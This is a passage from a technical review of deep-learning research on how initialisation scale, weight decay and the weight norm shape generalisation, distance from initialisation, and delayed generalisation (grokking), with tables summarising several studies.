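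Mehta and colleagues also measured the size of the first layer's gradient relative to its weights. This ratio fell as σ rose, so the weights could not move far relative to their initial values. Networks with large σ therefore stayed near their initialisation, yet they memorised while fitting correct labels with ordinary SGD. At large σ, this contradicts claim 2 more directly than the poisoned networks did, because no extra labels or earlier training steered these networks towards a bad fit.

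Sine units are unusual in image classification, and the effect was milder with ReLU units, where test accuracy fell and then levelled off above chance. Multiplying the first layer of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number multiplies all its outputs by that number, so its predictions don't change. But the larger outputs change the loss and its gradients, and Mehta and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to this. Claim 2 can therefore hold when the starting weights are moderate in size and fail when they are large.

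### Initialisation scale in a ResNet

Das and colleagues measured how much the scale of the starting weights matters under different training methods. Their main network was ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network with batch normalisation and 6.58 million weights, trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They drew each starting weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, so σ_w = 1 is a conventional choice. In the main experiment they trained 6,250 networks, one for each combination of 25 values of σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. Each network trained for 300 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell. They reported test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

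The table gives results for batches of 128. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest average accuracy across the scales tested. The first and second-to-last rows cover 25 scales, the standard recipe covers two, and the other rows cover five each. The penalty is a term added to the loss that shrinks the weights, as weight decay does. The middle rows include some results from single runs.

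| Training method | σ_w = 0.1 | σ_w = 1 | σ_w = 2.5 | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 85.0% | 67.5% | 58.6% | 26.5 |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 88.1% | 75.6% | 64.3% | 23.8 |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 77.2% | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty 0.001 | 88.4% | 78.5% | 71.1% | 17.4 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty 0.01 | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 0.3 |
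| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 86.9% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe | 94.2% | not tested | 94.2% | 0.0 |

In the first row, even the networks with poor test accuracy had fitted their training data, and too little training did not explain the poor accuracy. Das and colleagues extended the low-rate SGD runs to 5,000 epochs, with one seed per setting, and the spread hardly changed. With batches of 16, it was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs.

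Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay cannot explain its small spread. Two other optimisers, AdamW and Muon, had spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points. Adding momentum to SGD with a low learning rate halved the spread with batches of 16 but barely reduced it with batches of 128. Data augmentation reduced the spread for plain SGD from 26.5 to 18.9 points. In ResNets with 56 and 110 layers, plain SGD starting from large weights often failed even to fit the training set.

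The initialisation scale matters even in a network with batch normalisation. Doubling the weights that feed a normalised unit leaves its output unchanged but halves their gradient, so a step at the same learning rate turns the weight vector only a quarter as far. Raising σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 makes the weights 25 times as long and each turn 625 times as small, at least early in training. The final layer has no batch normalisation after it, so it can still fit the labels while the earlier features change very slowly. This would make the runs with large σ_w nearly lazy, which fits their poor test accuracy, though only a comparison of kernels could confirm this.

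### How training erases the starting scale

A network with two weights shows why more epochs of the same training do not help. Let it predict abx for an input x. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab, very short gradient steps give

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2gab, so training can fit the label but cannot change their difference, D = a² − b². The same is true of the four-weight model. Setting a = u + v and b = u − v turns u² − v² into ab and D into 4uv, which stays at 4α² throughout training.

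Das and colleagues use this model to explain what makes a network forget its starting scale. Each step of finite length η multiplies D by 1 − η²g². This factor is extremely close to 1 for an ordinary learning rate and reaches 1 once the gradient vanishes, but noise from small batches keeps the gradient from vanishing. Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies D by e^(−2λt) over a training time t. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, which destroys the balance between a and b and changes D much faster.

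They summarise each effect by a quantity that accumulates over K training steps of length η with batches of b examples.

| Source of forgetting | Accumulated strength |
|---|---|
| Noise and finite steps in SGD | Kη²/b |
| Weight decay or an equivalent penalty | Kηλ |
| Adam and similar optimisers | Kη |

For low-rate SGD with batches of 128, Kη²/b is only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the spread falls to 9.7 points. The low-rate runs would need almost two million epochs to reach 4.7.

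The penalty shows a similar threshold. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty of 0.001 gives Kηλ = 0.94 and leaves a spread of 17.4 points, while a penalty of 0.005 gives Kηλ = 4.7 and leaves a spread of 0.9 points. In the two-weight model, the first value of Kηλ would leave about 15% of D and the second less than 0.01%. Das and colleagues proved the time scales for linear networks, not for ResNets, and present them as a way of organising their results.

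The final weight norm can show whether the starting scale is still visible in the weights, but it does not measure how far they moved from initialisation. Under SGD with a low learning rate, a larger initial norm led to a larger final norm, while under Adam, AdamW and Muon, the norms moved towards a common range.

If runs with different initial norms end at the same norm, they must move some minimum total distance. The initial norms at σ_w = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5 differ by a factor of 25. If they are 4 and 100, for example, the two runs must move at least 96 in total to finish with equal norms, so at least one of them must move 48 or more. Yet Adam's test accuracies at these two scales differ by only a few points, so good solutions do not all lie within the same small distance of their starting points.

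### What the usual initialisation contributes

Plain SGD with a low learning rate reached only 67.5% from the conventional start, σ_w = 1, compared with 85.0% from smaller weights and 94.2% for the standard recipe. It should have done better if the region around the conventional start were the main source of good generalisation. The standard recipe includes data augmentation and a higher learning rate, so erasing the starting scale cannot account for its whole advantage. But its success shows that a network can generalise without preserving the starting scale.

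This recipe makes about 62,500 updates with batches of 128 at an average learning rate of about 0.05, and its momentum of 0.9 makes steady steps about ten times as long. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the accumulated shrinkage is about 62,500 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.0005, or 16, so the part of a weight inherited directly from its starting value is multiplied by e^(−16), which leaves less than a millionth of it. Unless the gradients happen to rebuild the starting vector, the network ends at least about one initial norm from its starting point. Liu and colleagues' ratios for their standard recipe imply a distance of 0.8 to 1.3 initial norms, which agrees with this estimate.

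"Close to the start" describes such a network poorly. The starting weights still determine whether training gets going. Das and colleagues conclude that in well-regularised training the initial scale mainly helps with stability and depth, and that any advantage it gives to the final predictor disappears. Their deeper networks failed at large scales, which fits this conclusion.

They tested the standard recipe only at the two extreme scales, and with batches of 16 some of its runs nearly diverged and never fully recovered. They also varied only the scale of the starting weights. Even if training removes the effect of that scale, networks could still end in different places depending on the direction of their starting weights, because early gradients depend on the random features present at the start. There could still be a benign region around each starting point, but it would have to be wide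 enough to include solutions whose distance from the start equals the norm of the initial weights.

### Pretrained weights as the starting point

Many networks are now pretrained on a large general data set and then fine-tuned on the task of interest, often with few examples. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain useful features, which changes what it means to stay near the starting point. The PAC-Bayes bound suits this setting because its prior can be centred on the pretrained weights, as long as pretraining did not use the fine-tuning examples.

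*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extended the diagonal model to fine-tuning after pretraining. Each coefficient in the extended model is the difference between two products, each of a hidden weight and an output weight. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained hidden weights, with the output weights reset to a fixed size. Features that were useful in pretraining start with larger hidden weights, so fine-tuning can use them while moving the weights less.

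In the lazy limit that depends on pretraining, fine-tuning finds the fit with the smallest value of

Σ βᵢ² / |pᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the coefficient that feature i had after pretraining. Return to the example x = (1, 2), y = 2, with the second feature as the only one that matters. If pretraining left coefficients of 0.1 and 1, fine-tuning gives (0.05, 0.98), with an error of 0.003. If it left them the other way round, fine-tuning gives (1.43, 0.29), with an error of 2.55. The lazy solution from equal weights had an error of 0.2. Staying lazy near a pretrained start is thus very good when pretraining picked out the right features and very bad when it picked out the wrong ones.

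Very large starting weights make fine-tuning lazy and remove the benefit of pretraining, because all features again start on nearly equal terms. If the hidden weights start out very small relative to the output weights in pretraining, fine-tuning becomes fully rich and favours a sparse rule, whether or not the earlier task used the same features. Between these limits, the network can both reuse its old features and select among them. Anguita and colleagues proved that it cannot do both fully, so the best scale depends on how many features the two tasks share and how sparse the new task is.

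They tested these predictions on a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. As predicted, scaling down the early layers before pretraining improved generalisation after fine-tuning, and scaling up the whole network made it worse, though the ordering of results across individual scales was not always consistent. Fine-tuning also compressed the network's features while keeping them aligned with the pretrained ones, a sign of rich training that still uses the pretrained features.

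A pretrained start can also make the weights travel farther. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, studied logistic regression starting from weights whose norm is proportional to a large number R, as it would be after long training on an earlier task. If those weights misclassify some of the new examples, training must first correct the mistakes, which requires moving the weights a distance proportional to R. In their two-dimensional example, the weights end this stage about 1.06 times their initial norm away from where they started, whatever the value of R. Large starting weights make a multilayer network lazy because its later layers multiply the effect of a small change, but they do not make logistic regression lazy in this way because it has no later layers.

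Once training has corrected the mistakes, it increases the smallest margin. The weights approach the same final direction from any starting point, as in the logistic regression result that Hoffer and colleagues cited, but their path depends on where they started. During training, the loss on a separate evaluation set can rise in proportion to R, even if it is close to zero at the start and end. In one of Xiao and Jia's examples, the peak is about R/25, so the loss would reach about 40 for R = 1,000. A model whose training stops partway can therefore predict far worse than either the pretrained model or the fully trained one.

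## Delayed generalisation and the weight norm, 2022 to 2026

Some networks memorise their training set early and generalise only much later, an effect known as grokking. A single run therefore passes through both a memorising solution and a general one, from the same starting weights and on correct labels. If memorising solutions lie farther from initialisation, as claim 2 says, the memorising solution should be the farther one in these runs. In runs that begin with enlarged weights, the general solution is farther. The result is less certain for ordinary starting weights, because most researchers tracked the weight norm and not the distance from initialisation.

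### Modular arithmetic

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the design behind language models, to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the entries alone.

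Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the missing entries improved little until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. This run used Adam without weight decay.

Training on less data made the delay longer. On a table of 14,400 entries for combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50% when the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table. For some operations, the network never generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

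Power and colleagues also compared weight decay towards the origin with weight decay towards the starting weights. Both improved generalisation on the permutation table, but decay towards the origin worked better and more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. Hu and colleagues' distance penalty had the problem that it also stopped networks from fitting wrong labels. Here all the labels were correct, and every method reached 100% training accuracy within about 10,000 updates. So a pull towards the starting weights can help even a network that fits all its training data, which gives claim 3 some support. But this pull also limits the norm, since ‖w‖ cannot exceed ‖w₀‖ plus the distance travelled. The better results from decay towards the origin also suggest that the starting weights are not the best reference point on this task.

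### What a falling norm implies about distance

The weight norm often falls as a grokking network generalises. The size of the starting weights determines whether the network is then moving away from its initialisation or back towards it. The norms in the table are invented, and the distances follow from the triangle inequality.

| | Initial norm | Norm when memorising | Norm when generalising | Distance when memorising | Distance when generalising |
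|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged start | 100 | 98 | 20 | Possibly as little as 2 | At least 80 |
| Ordinary start | 30 | 100 | 25 | At least 70 | At most 55 |

In the first row, the memorising solution can be very close to the start, but the general one cannot. In the second row, the general solution must be closer, as claim 2 predicts. Published experiments include runs that resemble each row.

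### A favourable band of norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that solutions that generalise lie in a band of moderate weight norms, with memorising solutions at larger norms. They trained networks while rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, and recorded the training and test losses for each norm. Training loss followed an L-shaped curve, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss followed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at a moderate norm.

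On this account, a network that starts with large weights quickly finds a memorising solution nearby. The gradient there almost vanishes, and weight decay of strength γ slowly shrinks the weights as e^(−γt). Reaching the favourable norm w_c from a starting norm w₀ takes a time of

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay, γ, should therefore double the delay. In a small regression problem with starting weights twice the usual size, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on γ. With starting weights half the usual size, the model generalised quickly at every level of weight decay.

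Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on MNIST with the same method, after cutting the training set to 1,000 images and enlarging the starting weights. In one set of runs, they made the starting weights nine times larger than standard. A network that shrank to the standard starting norm would end up at least 0.89 times its own starting norm away from where it began. By their account, the memorising solution it found first was close to the starting point. This result is in the first row of the table and contradicts claim 2.

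Their transformer, trained on addition modulo 113 from ordinary starting weights, behaved more like the case in the second row. Its weight norm rose well above the initial value during memorisation, then fell below that value as the network generalised. If the peak was more than three times the initial norm, the memorising solution was more than two initial norms from the starting weights, and the generalising solution was less than two. If the peak was lower, the norms alone do not show which solution was farther from the starting weights.

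Even if the general solution was closer to initialisation than the memorising one, it was still not close. As with the standard recipe on CIFAR-10, weight decay nearly erases the starting weights, leaving less than 1% of their values after 5,000 steps. A network that generalises this late therefore probably ends at least about one initial norm from where it started.

When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reduced the transformer's starting weights and held the norm at 0.8 of its usual initial value, grokking nearly disappeared, and training and test accuracy rose almost together.

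Two other accounts explain why weight decay should favour the general solution. Nanda, Chan and colleagues argue in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that the general solution needs smaller weights than memorising does to reach the same training loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues call this efficiency in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), and add that the efficient solution is slower to learn. They predicted, and then observed, that a network that had generalised perfectly would go back to memorising if training continued on too small a data set. Which solution needs the smaller weight norm therefore depends on the amount of data.

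### Shrinking without turning

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, pointed out a gap in the idea of a favourable band of weight norms. Rescaling a ReLU network without biases does not change its predicted classes, so any classifier available at one norm is available at every norm. The norm can therefore matter only through its effect on training.

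They proved what that effect is for very large starting weights and small weight decay. The starting weights are α times a fixed vector w̄, with an initial output of zero, and the learning rate is infinitesimally small. For a long time the weights then stay close to

w(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) w̄,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The vector shrinks but barely turns. While its norm is still large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the training data, so the network predicts as a lazy one would, with the tangent kernel it had at the start. Near t = (1/λ) log α the norm is too small for this to work, and training soon moves towards a solution with a small norm or a wide margin. The proof makes the change sharp, which matches the sudden jump in test accuracy.

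Lyu and colleagues' formula also gives the distance from initialisation. The table uses α = 100 and a vector w̄ of length 1, and ignores the small turn needed to fit the data.

| Time, in units of 1/λ | Norm | Distance from initialisation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | Lazy |
| 1 | 37 | 63 | Lazy |
| 2.3 | 10 | 90 | Lazy |
| 4.6 | 1 | 99 | About to change |

If the lazy solution generalises badly, memorising fits occur at every distance from close to zero up to almost the full initial norm. The general solution that follows has a small norm, so its distance is also close to the initial norm of about 100. Distance from initialisation therefore cannot distinguish memorising fits from the general solution in this setting. The direction of the weights is a better indicator, because it stays near its starting value during memorisation and changes when the network generalises.

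Lyu and colleagues illustrated the result with the squared-weight model that Woodworth and colleagues had used. The labels depended on 3 of 100,000 features. Ignoring constants, learning them takes on the order of 300,000 examples with lazy training and about 100 with rich training. With 256 examples, the network first memorised the training data and later reached 100% test accuracy.

They then reversed the outcome by changing the data. When the true rule used all the features and left a wide gap between the classes, the lazy solution reached 100% test accuracy, and further training reduced this to nearly 50%, an effect they call "misgrokking". Here the network generalised while its weights kept their starting direction, whereas in the previous example it generalised only after they had turned. Whether staying near the start helps depends on whether the features present at initialisation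 suit the data.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two phases more generally, with fast convergence to the lazy solution and then a slow drift to the rich one.

### Grokking with a rising norm

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking can occur without weight decay. They trained a network of 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, and the weight norm rose during training. They argue that a large initial norm delays generalisation because it makes training lazy, and that other ways of making training lazy should have the same effect.

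To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant and kept the starting weights unchanged. Larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it, both on MNIST and in a transformer trained on modular addition. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 eliminated grokking, and raising the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

A network's initial features also affect whether and when it generalises. Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels of a random data set with single eigenvectors of the initial tangent kernel. With the top eigenvector as the labels, the network generalised at once. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from that amount of data. In the kernel theory, fitting the later eigenvectors requires the weights to move furthest. Kumar and colleagues note that the linear approximation may fail over such a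 long distance, and that the network then starts to learn features.

Their account implies that, with squared error, the lazy phase moves towards the fit nearest the initialisation in the linearised network, so a different fit found later must be farther away, to the extent that the linear approximation holds. They also measured the distance from initialisation divided by the initial norm. In a two-layer network, one combination of output scale and initialisation scale controlled both this relative distance and the final test loss. Lazier networks move less, and the laziest generalised worst, so a short distance accompanied poor generalisation here.

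Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary, because a transformer trained with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) left its linear approximation early but still grokked.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. An ℓ₁ penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours solutions with few nonzero weights, and a nuclear-norm penalty favours low-rank matrices. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights grew while the network generalised.

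The earlier example, x = (1, 2) with label 2, shows how this can happen in a linear model with two weights. Gradient descent from the origin first reaches (0.4, 0.8), which has norm 0.89. A weak ℓ₁ penalty then moves the weights slowly along the line of perfect fits to about (0, 1), which has norm 1. If only the second feature matters, the error falls from 0.2 to almost zero, while both the norm and the distance from initialisation rise by 12%. Weak weight decay would have left the model near (0.4, 0.8).

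Notsawo and colleagues also proved a general result about the two phases. If the loss is steep enough around the start, training fits the data without leaving a ball around the initial weights. Reaching the solution that the penalty favours then takes a number of steps proportional to

D² / (ηβ),

where D is the distance from the memorising fit to that solution, η the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. The distance that governs the delay is therefore measured from the memorising fit, not from the initialisation. Under further assumptions, training with a very weak penalty converges inside the original ball. The ball can then contain both solutions, so its radius does not separate them.

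### Holding the norm in place

These findings do not establish whether the fall in the weight norm during grokking has any effect of its own. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, called the norm's causal role unclear. They consider the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights, more important.

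In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the network generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 55, a figure that varied by only 1% to 2% as the share of the addition table used for training changed. They then repeated the runs, but from a point after memorisation they rescaled the weights at every step to keep the norm fixed. The table gives median times over 16 runs at a learning rate of 0.001.

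| Norm held at | Relative to the usual value | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every one of these norms, so it does not have to cross a threshold at 55. But the delay grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the held norm relative to the usual one. A norm 10% higher about doubled the delay, although the growth slowed at the top of the range. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the run in the last row would have looked like permanent memorisation. The high test losses that *Omnigrok* found at large norms may also be partly due to stopping too early, since those runs had a fixed length.

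The effective learning rate explains little of this delay. From the first row to the last, the norm rises by a factor of 1.5 and the time by a factor of 19. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 2.5 in the first row and 1.7 in the last.

The evidence that a low norm speeds up generalisation is weaker. Holding the norm low helped no more than stronger weight decay did, so the speed-up may be ordinary regularisation. In the smallest task, addition modulo 31, a norm 15% below the usual value stopped the network from generalising within the time allowed. Rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue freely changed the time to generalise by at most about 15%.

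The weight norm's effect on the delay also depends on the network's design. In a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales intermediate values to a standard size, no single weight norm had a strong effect. When Truong and colleagues removed the normalisation, the delay returned and grew about twice as steeply with the norm. They conclude that the norm controls the timing of generalisation in networks where it sets the scale of the outputs.

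In these runs ‖w‖ was fixed, so the distance from initialisation could change only through the angle between the current and starting weights. Truong and colleagues did not report that angle. But the network moved from a memorising solution to a general one at the same norm, so the norm cannot distinguish the two.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes a second intervention, an extra loss term that encourages a network's internal features to match the true structure of the task. The term raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet the fastest network trained with it generalised 2.75 times as quickly as the same run without it. When 15 ordinary runs were forced to follow the same sequence of norms without the extra term, none generalised. Their outputs grew extremely large and training stalled. These runs might have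 generalised after a very long delay, but the successful runs show that a network whose features match the task can generalise early at twice the usual norm.

The norm therefore partly determines when some networks generalise, but not whether they can. With an ℓ₁ penalty or without weight decay, it can move in the wrong direction, so it is not a reliable marker of generalisation either. Observational studies cannot show whether the norm is a cause or only a marker. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations on modular arithmetic and found that the norm fell steadily during the transition. The amount of data affected timing most: doubling it made networks generalise about four times as fast, whereas doubling the weight decay shortened the time by about a third.

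Luo (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, gives the clearest geometric picture for Adam with weight decay. In this picture, random starting weights lie on a thin outer shell, memorising solutions lie on a shell inside it, and generalising solutions lie in the core. A network moving inwards therefore reaches the memorising solutions first. If this is right, claim 2 has the order backwards for such networks. Luo's picture does not fit the transformer in *Omnigrok*, whose norm rose before it fell, so the arrangement probably depends on the starting scale.

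### From arithmetic tables to ordinary training

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark give two reasons why ordinary image classifiers rarely grok. Standard starting weights are usually no larger than the favourable norm, so the norm does not need a long time to fall. Raw images are also a fairly good representation to begin with. Better features raise test accuracy on MNIST from about 95% towards 100%, while on an arithmetic table they raise it from chance to 100%. In their experiment with all 60,000 MNIST images, training and test loss behaved alike and grokking did not occur. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025), a position paper, similarly treats grokking as a special case of a poorly initialised network in the lazy regime.

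Arithmetic tables are an unusually hard test for the distance hypothesis because their numbers appear as arbitrary symbols. These symbols give an untrained network no useful similarities, so the fits that are easiest to reach from initialisation tend to generalise poorly. Photographs of the same class already produce similar gradients at initialisation, as Li and colleagues found for aeroplanes and cars, so fits near initialisation have a better chance of generalising well. A failure of claim 2 on modular addition does not imply that it fails on CIFAR-10, but it does rule out any version of the claim that ignores the data.

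Delayed generalisation may not be a single phenomenon. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a delayed, abrupt fall in test error in a linear network that could not memorise its noisy training data. That network therefore had no memorising solution whose distance from initialisation could be compared with that of the generalising solution.
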